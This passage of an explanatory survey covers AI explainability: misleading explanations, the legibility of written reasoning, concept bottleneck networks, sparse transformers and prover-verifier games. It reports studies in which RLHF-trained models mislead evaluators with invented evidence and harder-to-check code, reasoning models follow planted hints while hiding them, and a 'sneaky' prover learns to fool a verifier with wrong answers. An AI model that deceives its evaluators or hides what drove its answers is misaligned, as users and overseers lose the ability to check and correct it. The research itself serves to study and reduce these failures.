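|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and both records | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with both records, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups were small, but the differences were too large to dismiss. The students trusted the model despite a warning that the explanations showed only correlations. They may have been harder to mislead than most people, since the researchers had already made them think about race and gender.

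All three explanations reproduced the model's outputs almost equally well, which is possible because facts about people are correlated. An explanation can match the model's output in every case and still give the wrong reason, if it names one input and the model uses a different input that always has the same value as the first.

Misleading explanations in ordinary prose also win trust. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that over 200 people in an experiment placed nearly the same trust in misleading explanations of wrong answers as in honest explanations.

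### Training a model to win approval

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to build misleading explanations, but such explanations can also arise unintentionally. Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings.

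In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. For question answering, they tried general ratings from a public chatbot-comparison site and ratings made for this task. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest automatic tests, which predicted people's judgements almost as well as another person's judgement did.

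| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' correctness. The first model's arguments for its wrong answers became more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more believable. The second model's faulty programs became harder to read and more often passed the few tests that the students wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, so they had not become careless.

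When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more correct and misled people far less, so the problem was the reward. The models are outdated and the time limits were tight, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But the same time limits applied before and after training, and real users are often in a hurry too.

The training would also have misled the developers, who would have seen approval rise by as much as 14 points and concluded that the model was improving. A probe of the model's internals did little better than chance at detecting its faulty programs, although it almost perfectly detected those from a deliberately sabotaged model.

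### Plain explanations and wrong assistants

An explanation does not have to sound persuasive to make people follow advice. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Some also saw its explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

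People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. Mildly persuasive explanations also led to an increase, but it fell just short of significance. The increase was smaller with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups. An exploratory analysis suggests that explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often. If so, making explanations neutral will not prevent overreliance.

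In the third experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered reasoning questions and then received advice from GPT-4.5 on five of them. On the first four, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt about 95% sure of. Some students discussed each question with the assistant, while others saw only its answer. In half the conditions, students were told after each question whether they were right.

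The table shows how many students gave up their right answer on the fifth question.

| | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Discussion, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Answer only, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Across all conditions, discussion persuaded 42% of students and a bare answer 17%. The assistant's arguments more than doubled its influence, although every argument on this question was for a false claim. Feedback helped students learn to distrust a bad assistant. Without it, those who had heard four wrong arguments were no more sceptical than those who had heard four right ones. (The difference between 38% and 48% may be due to chance.)

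The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the wrong answer, which is not the goal of ordinary assistants. The lack of feedback is more typical of everyday use, since people often ask for advice when they do not know the answer and cannot check it soon afterwards.

### Whether written reasons reflect what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, and researchers have several ways to check whether it is one.

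Researchers can alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four ways to do this: skipping the reasoning, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the model probably did not depend on that step. A paraphrase, however, should leave the answer unchanged. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that models relied heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

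Researchers can also plant an influence and see whether the model admits to it. *CRoS* (2026) describes a strict version:

1. Choose open-ended questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Add a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count the share of these in which its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models trained to reason at length described such influences much more reliably than other models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reported that these models were generally more faithful, but found that they still sometimes gave unfaithful reasons.

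The most recent figures come from Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, who tested eleven models on difficult multiple-choice science questions. They used only questions that a model could answer in at least half its attempts. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in the data accompanying the question, while a complex hint required a calculation to work out. The researchers counted how often a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint.

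With simple hints, the result ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. The highest result with complex hints was 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints and almost always said so.

A likely reason is that a model can copy a simple hint silently but has to write out a calculation to complete it. If so, written reasons are most dependable when the model needs them to reach the answer. However, the experiment could not rule out that models are less likely to follow a hint when they have to work through it in writing.

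Dhoot and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-3, through its training. After training on example answers, it followed simple hints most often but also disclosed them most often. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer the better of two answers, it followed fewer hints but concealed more of them, often by arguing for the hinted answer as if it had reached it independently. Chua and Evans had also found evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, make reasoning less faithful. Both results fit the view that rewarding preferred answers also rewards plausible reasons, though the OLMo-3 evidence covers only one family of models.

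Even when a model depends on its written reasoning, readers may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in solutions to mathematics problems. They had small Qwen3 models restart 50 times from each point in a solution, and calculated:

importance of a step = chance of the same final answer after the step − chance before it

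A user who follows every step of a model's solution may still not know which steps produced the answer. In one geometry solution, the model checked twice for an error. The first check made no difference. The second, which was worded much the same, uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models used to pick out the important steps from the text beat a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score that the noisy measurements allowed. A judge trained for the task did much better on solutions with wrong answers, but still did poorly on those with right ones.

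### Testing explanations before showing them

One way to handle the conflict is to test explanations for faithfulness first and let users choose only among those that pass. In the X-ray example, a minimum faithfulness score of 0.5 would leave only the heatmap of the tag.

Whether an explanation appears faithful depends on the test. Lakkaraju and Bastani's three explanations would all pass a test of agreement with the model's outputs. A tester who changed only a defendant's race and watched the output would have caught the two explanations that left race out, but only if she had thought to test for it. Hint tests have the same limitation. They check whether a model's explanation mentions an influence that researchers planted, so they can miss influences that nobody suspects. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models seemed faithful but left key factors out of their reasoning.

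A test of faithfulness also becomes less reliable when a company runs many explanations through it. If the test wrongly passes 5% of unfaithful explanations, and the company tries 50 that are persuasive but unfaithful, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, assuming the errors are independent. If users then choose the explanation they like best, they may well choose an unfaithful one.

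Tests of faithfulness may also work worst where users need them most. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports in its subtitle that detecting unfaithful reasoning with metrics "fails where models are wrong".

### Different views of one faithful account

Developers and users can see different explanations. Herman proposed explaining a network in two steps. Researchers first build the most faithful account they can, such as a decision tree with 40 levels, and compare it with the network without asking anyone whether they like it. They then shorten it for a particular reader, perhaps to 10 levels. The developer keeps the full tree, and anyone can check the short version against it. Gilpin and colleagues similarly wanted systems to offer more detailed descriptions alongside simple ones, and researchers to judge a method across the whole range from simple to complete.

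Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with six more of their law students, who could explore the biased model by asking, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and the students knew what to ask because the researchers had already surveyed them about unacceptable inputs. Someone who suspects nothing may never open the detailed view, so somebody still has to decide what the short version can safely leave out.

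The proposal also assumes that a faithful full account exists. Gilpin and colleagues describe a method that turns a deep network into a closely matching decision tree, but the trees can be very large and take a lot of time and memory to build. A language model's chain of thought is much easier to obtain, but it can't serve as the full account if it leaves out the hint that decided the answer.

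## What networks built to be understandable give up in accuracy

An explanation added to a finished network may not match what the network does. Some researchers therefore build networks that people can read directly, so that the explanation is part of the computation. The usual objection is that making a network readable makes it less accurate.

### Reading the trade-off as a frontier

Suppose a developer could list every possible model for a task, with its accuracy and some measure of how understandable it is. The models with the best accuracy at each level of understandability form a frontier. The developer can make a model on the frontier more understandable only by giving up accuracy, but can improve a model below it on both measures.

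For models made of if-then rules, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, puts the exchange into a formula. The developer looks for the model that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

Here λ is the accuracy the developer would give up to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, the model gets another rule only if that rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the exact minimum is hard, and older methods that add rules one at a time may end up with 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate, which leaves the model far below the frontier.

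### Whether the trade-off is a myth

Rudin called it a myth that understandable models are necessarily less accurate. She criticised a well-known diagram from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The axes had no units, and the curve was not based on any data.

Her best-known counterexample is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using so many inputs also makes data errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one wrong (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

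In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct problems in the data. Being able to understand the models therefore improved accuracy, much as explanations help developers repair deep networks.

Rudin's general argument is that when many different models are nearly as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is probably simple. The set of all these nearly-as-accurate models is called the "Rashomon set", and it is often large because many different models often fit limited data about equally well.

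She also rejected explaining a black box afterwards, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. She proposed banning black boxes for some high-stakes decisions wherever an understandable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate understandable models are on the same task.

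Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, replied that some explanations of black boxes are faithful, and that even an incomplete one may be enough to expose a fault. They also pointed out that Rudin had not proved either step of the Rashomon argument. The set of accurate models may be small, and a large set may not contain a simple model. Even a decision tree becomes hard to understand if it grows big enough. A developer also may not be able to find a good simple model in time, even knowing that one exists.

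They therefore added development time to the trade-off. With a fixed amount of time, a developer has to choose between accuracy and understandability, but more time may improve both. A fair comparison would give a team that explains a black box as much time as a team that builds a readable model.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of data in mind. In a table, every column already means something, such as age or debt, and a short rule can use it directly. A single pixel means almost nothing, so an image model has to construct its own variables. Crook and colleagues noted that researchers spent decades designing such variables by hand for images and language, and that deep networks then did far better with variables they had learned. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables, and she accepted that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision.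 COMPAS is also an odd comparison, since experts designed it without machine learning. The three rules show that courts don't need COMPAS, but they leave open whether some other black box could be more accurate.

A readable model doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In the apartment experiments described earlier, people who saw the model's formula were worse at noticing its mistakes.

### Concept bottleneck networks

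For images, Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts from the training images, such as a sparrow's head, and that were about as accurate as the networks they came from. A more common approach is the concept bottleneck described earlier, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested on deep networks. If *g* is the part that scores the concepts in an image *x*, and *f* is the part that predicts the answer from those scores, joint training minimises:

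loss = error of *f*(*g*(*x*)) on the answer + λ · error of *g*(*x*) on the concepts

When λ is near zero, the network can use the concept scores for anything, while a large λ forces them to match the labels. Koh and colleagues also trained *g* and *f* separately. In the sequential version, *f* learns from the scores that *g* predicts, and in the independent version it learns from the true concept labels.

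They used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. They also used 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs. The knee network predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The table gives its root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

| Network | Birds: accuracy | Knees: error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 0.441 |
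| Ordinary, also trained to predict the concepts | 83.8% | 0.425 |
| Bottleneck, joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |

On knees, the bottleneck did no worse than the ordinary network, which makes sense because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On birds, the best bottleneck scored 2.4 points lower than the ordinary network. It scored 3.7 points lower than the network in the second row, which is a fairer comparison because that network also learned from the concept labels but could use everything else in the photograph.

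As with the newsgroup classifiers, the network with the lower held-out accuracy, here the joint bottleneck, did better on different data. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had its own type of background in training and a different one in the test. The joint bottleneck's accuracy was 51.8% and the ordinary network's was 37.3%. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues called this a toy experiment and did not expect every set of concepts to help.

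A bottleneck also lets users correct the network. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that score, and *f* recalculates the grade. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, well below the ordinary network's. A program supplied the true values, so a user would have to make no mistakes to match this result. The independent version gained most from corrections but was slightly worse without them. When λ was too small, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error, which suggests that the scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after.

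### Information that leaks past the concepts

Suppose two species of gull both have yellow beaks, and the network scores "yellow beak" at 0.97 for one and 0.93 for the other. The second part of the network can learn to tell the gulls apart by this difference. A user who sees "yellow beak" for both will misunderstand how the network decided. (These numbers are invented.)

Researchers call this leakage. A concept score leaks information about the answer if:

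*I*(predicted concept; answer) > *I*(true concept; answer)

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found an early sign of the problem when attributions for the concepts did not pick out anything meaningful in the images. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a network used its score for "young" to store the name of a basketball team, which helped it answer "male". Leakage does not lower accuracy, so a developer can easily miss it.

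A model can have a low leakage score because it bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and two newer designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image. One way to reduce leakage, from *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to add a part that predicts each internal representation from its concept alone, which makes the representation less likely to hold other information.

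*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because few sets of concepts are complete. If nobody labelled "scales", a network that uses only the labelled concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. On the bird photographs, the designs that limit leakage lost more accuracy as the number of concepts fell. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training networks to predict accurately when every concept is set to its true value, so that corrections still work despite the leakage.

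This would keep the network useful to someone who corrects it, but it would be less help to someone who reads the concepts to decide whether to trust an answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with incomplete concepts, even a network without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But such a network computes its answer from the listed concepts alone, so a user can see that it had no information about scales. With leakage, the list looks the same but may omit the real reason for the answer, so the network gains part of its accuracy by making its explanation less faithful.

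### Language models with named concepts

The problem of incomplete concepts is extreme in language, because no short list of concepts covers everything people write about. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that add a second, unlabelled channel for information the concepts leave out.

The company Guide Labs did this on a large scale with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they first built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses a token, an extra module splits its internal state *h* into three parts:

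*h* = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The last step is linear, so each possible token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. Training sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones to discourage leakage. It also penalised overlap between known and unknown concepts and randomly dropped the remainder.

Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the module reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale, and that larger models predicted the labelled concepts more accurately. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

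These results are encouraging for accuracy, but an "exact" breakdown of a token's score can still leave much of it unexplained. In an invented example, if a score of 6 consists of 2 from known concepts, 3.5 from unknown ones and 0.5 from the remainder, a person can name the reasons for only a third of it. The module also comes after the main body of the network, so it shows which concepts favoured a token, but the many layers that produced those concepts remain as hard to read as in any other model.

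### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make those inner layers readable. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections to trace.

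To measure understandability, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could do the job:

1. Give every node (a neuron or a channel that carries information) a switch.
2. Freeze each switched-off node at its average activation.
3. Train the switches to minimise the error on the task plus the size of the circuit.
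4. Count the connections that remain once the circuit reaches a fixed level of performance.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates its type. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Deleting only the circuits' few nodes severely damaged performance on the tasks.

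Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. The model decided whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, so increasing the model's size improves the trade-off between the two.

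Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models. The researchers also could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable. Small circuits are an imperfect measure of understanding, and the researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides further evidence that sparse models are easier to understand. It found that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models.

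Sparse models may be most useful for understanding ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. If this works for harder tasks, a company could keep its accurate model and study the readable one. So far, the evidence comes from only two simple tasks.

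### Networks that look where people look

A network may also be easier to understand if it relies on the parts of an image that people would use. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared gradient heatmaps from 84 networks with maps from an online game, in which players marked the parts of a picture that would help a partner recognise the object. It reported how well each network matched these maps as a percentage of how well people matched one another.

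DenseNet121 matched people best, at 38%. As networks became more accurate than DenseNet121, they matched people less well. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, matched people only 22%, no better than a network with 63% accuracy. Fel and colleagues suggest that newer networks may owe part of their accuracy to shortcuts in ImageNet, the collection used for the test.

They then trained four networks with an added penalty:

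loss = classification error + λ · Σ ‖network's map − people's map‖

The sum covers several levels of blur, so the maps have to match both in outline and in detail. The full formula also standardises the maps, ignores their less important areas and penalises large weights. A vision transformer's match with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy rose by 4%, so by this measure the original network was well below the frontier.

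The X-ray experiments with attribution penalties showed that better heatmaps do not always mean a better network, but there is some independent evidence that the retrained transformer really changed. Fel and colleagues gave 199 people about half a second to say whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. The retrained transformer's accuracy at each level of hiding was closer to theirs, although its training did not aim for this. Its overall gain in accuracy is less certain, because the researchers do not describe checking whether their training recipe would have produced it without the penalty. They did check this for two of the other networks, which reached only their published accuracy.

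In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion using the same bird photographs as Koh and colleagues. They trained seven networks and scored heatmaps from four attribution methods by how well they separated the pixels inside a box around the bird from those outside. More accurate networks tended to have better heatmaps, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.75. However, ResNet-50 scored higher with all four methods than the most accurate network, Inception-V3, despite being 0.7 points less accurate.

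Seven networks is a very small sample, and the pattern depends on AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of them. Without AlexNet, the correlations calculated from the published scores lie between about −0.5 and 0.2. The sample also includes none of the newer designs, such as ConvNext, for which Fel and colleagues found the decline.

Jia and colleagues also used heatmaps to choose among 50 saved versions of each network trained to recognise kahikatea, a New Zealand tree. They had only about 53 validation images. Choosing by a weighted mix of accuracy and heatmap quality raised test accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points for six of the seven networks. These gains were measured using whichever weighting did best on the test images, so a developer who had to fix the weighting in advance should expect smaller gains.

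## What language models give up to make their reasoning checkable

Language models already write out their reasoning, so developers don't have to rebuild them around named concepts to make it readable. But developers teach models to reason largely by rewarding correct answers, which can make the written solutions harder to check even as the answers improve.

Legibility is how easily a person can check whether a written solution is correct. The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to write solutions that are easy to check as well as correct. Legibility is separate from faithfulness, because a solution can be easy to check even if the model found the answer another way.

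### Correct answers, unreadable solutions

In reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, a model writes many solutions to each problem, and a program checks only the final answers. Training then makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. If solving a problem three times reduces mistakes, the model learns to do that, even if the result is tedious to read. It can also leave out any step that only a reader would need.

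Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. In total, 75 people made 15,983 judgements of whether a solution was correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

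A model's written reasoning may also contribute little to its answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. To test whether the reasoning was enough for a reader, they deleted the answer from it and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work the answer out twice, once with the question and once from the reasoning alone. The share of cases in which the two results agreed, which they call "sufficiency", fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. On one task, which involved rearranging grids of numbers, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with none of the steps carried out. Where the reasoning ended up both insufficient and unimportant to the answer, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so rewarding correct answers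 did not train the model to keep its reasoning clear.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues tried to restore legibility with a game between two models. A large one, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores them. The prover's solutions are perfectly checkable if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: for every problem, the prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
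- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Let π(*x*) be the prover's solution to problem *x*, let *c* be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and let *v* be the verifier's score from 0 to 1. Completeness means that *c*(π(*x*)) = *v*(π(*x*)) = 1 for every *x*. Soundness means that for any rival prover π′, if *c*(π′(*x*)) = 0 then *v*(π′(*x*)) = 0. Without soundness, the verifier could accept every solution, and the prover would only have to be correct. Real networks don't fully satisfy either condition, so the researchers aimed to come close.

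The verifier stands in for a hurried person. The researchers hoped that if a weak model could check a solution, a person with little time could too. Their main verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round of the game has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
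2. The prover practises two roles through reinforcement learning. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it should write wrong ones that do.
3. The researchers add the new solutions, labelled as right or wrong, to the verifier's training data. They then start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The reward combines correctness with the verifier's score. The prover takes one role and writes a batch of solutions to the same problem, and *V*′ is a solution's score minus the batch's average. A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong.

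- If *V*′ > 0 and the solution fits the role, the reward is *V*′.
- If *V*′ > 0 and it does not fit, the reward is −*V*′.
- If *V*′ ≤ 0, the reward is −1.

### One round on a simple problem

One of OpenAI's examples concerns three ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. Suppose that the prover writes the same four solutions in each role, and that the verifier's average score for them is 1. (The scores are invented.)

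| Solution | Verifier's score | *V*′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Clear, with a slip: 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 36 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Jumbled steps, answer 45 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Jumbled steps, answer 36 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The helpful prover learns to write more solutions like the one in the first row, and the sneaky prover learns to write more like the one in the second. The third row may show one source of the legibility tax. A correct but jumbled solution earns the helpful prover less reward than a convincing wrong one, so if only a jumbled method works on a hard problem, training discourages that method.

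In the next round, the verifier's training data includes "5 × 9 = 36" with the label "wrong", and the trick stops working. In OpenAI's examples, the sneaky prover made this same error in round one, but by round three it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader has to go back to the question to see that the first one uses the wrong number.

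Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspected that the two roles soon settled into different styles, which let the verifier recognise wrong solutions by style without checking the mathematics.

### What the game achieved

Over the rounds, judges became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, which by the end were as legible as the model's solutions before any reinforcement learning. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the version trained for correctness alone. The loss in accuracy, or legibility tax, was therefore about 20 percentage points. OpenAI describes this result as half of the possible improvement, which implies that the model started at about 40%.

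The verifier also had to be the right size. Training became unstable and the solutions degenerated when the verifier was ten times smaller than the main one, while a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow.

The game also trains a model to deceive. Judges became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions from round to round, but this was a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. In the same pilot, rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was correct, did not measurably help the judges. This fits the finding of Wen and colleagues, described earlier, that training a model to win approval made its mistakes harder to catch. The game can avoid this problem only when the correct answers are known, and many of the questions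 people ask a model have no known answer.

### Leaving the solver alone

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning must be checkable, because their model had to use the same text to work out an answer and to justify it. They suggested letting one model reason in any form and having a second turn that reasoning into a readable solution.

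Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to restate the solver's solutions in a game with a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it is given the true answer and must argue for a different one. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator must still repeat the wrong answer, but it never earns a positive reward for making that answer convincing.

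| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Joint game, with one model for both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could lose almost no accuracy. Whether the restated solutions are easier to check is less clear. Kim and Lee found that they generally became shorter and better structured, but did not test their legibility with people. The joint game's low score may exaggerate the legibility tax, because its prover had to write a proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the loss.

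Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" if it reaches the solver's answer, whether or not it shows how the solver got there. Suppose the solver finds the father's age by multiplying every number in the question: 5 × 3 × 3 = 45. The translator could write out the proper steps, and a user could check them and safely accept 45. But a developer who read only the translation would miss the shortcut, which would fail on a question where the father was five *years* older. If the solver's answer were wrong, the translation might contain a different mistake from the solver's. To find the fault, the developer would have to read the solver's own working, which may not reflect its real computation either.

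### Keeping the reasoning in one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into the legibility problem in a much more capable model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it described how rewarding little besides correct answers raised the accuracy of a model called R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When training its successor, R1, DeepSeek added another reward:

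language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek rewarded its model according to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. If the target is English, reasoning with 180 English words and 20 Chinese ones gets a reward of 0.9. Calculating this reward takes far less compute than training a verifier, but it covers only one aspect of legibility, since nonsense in English gets the full reward. DeepSeek reported that the reward made the reasoning more readable and slightly reduced performance. In a test on a smaller model, performance fell in coding but not in mathematics.

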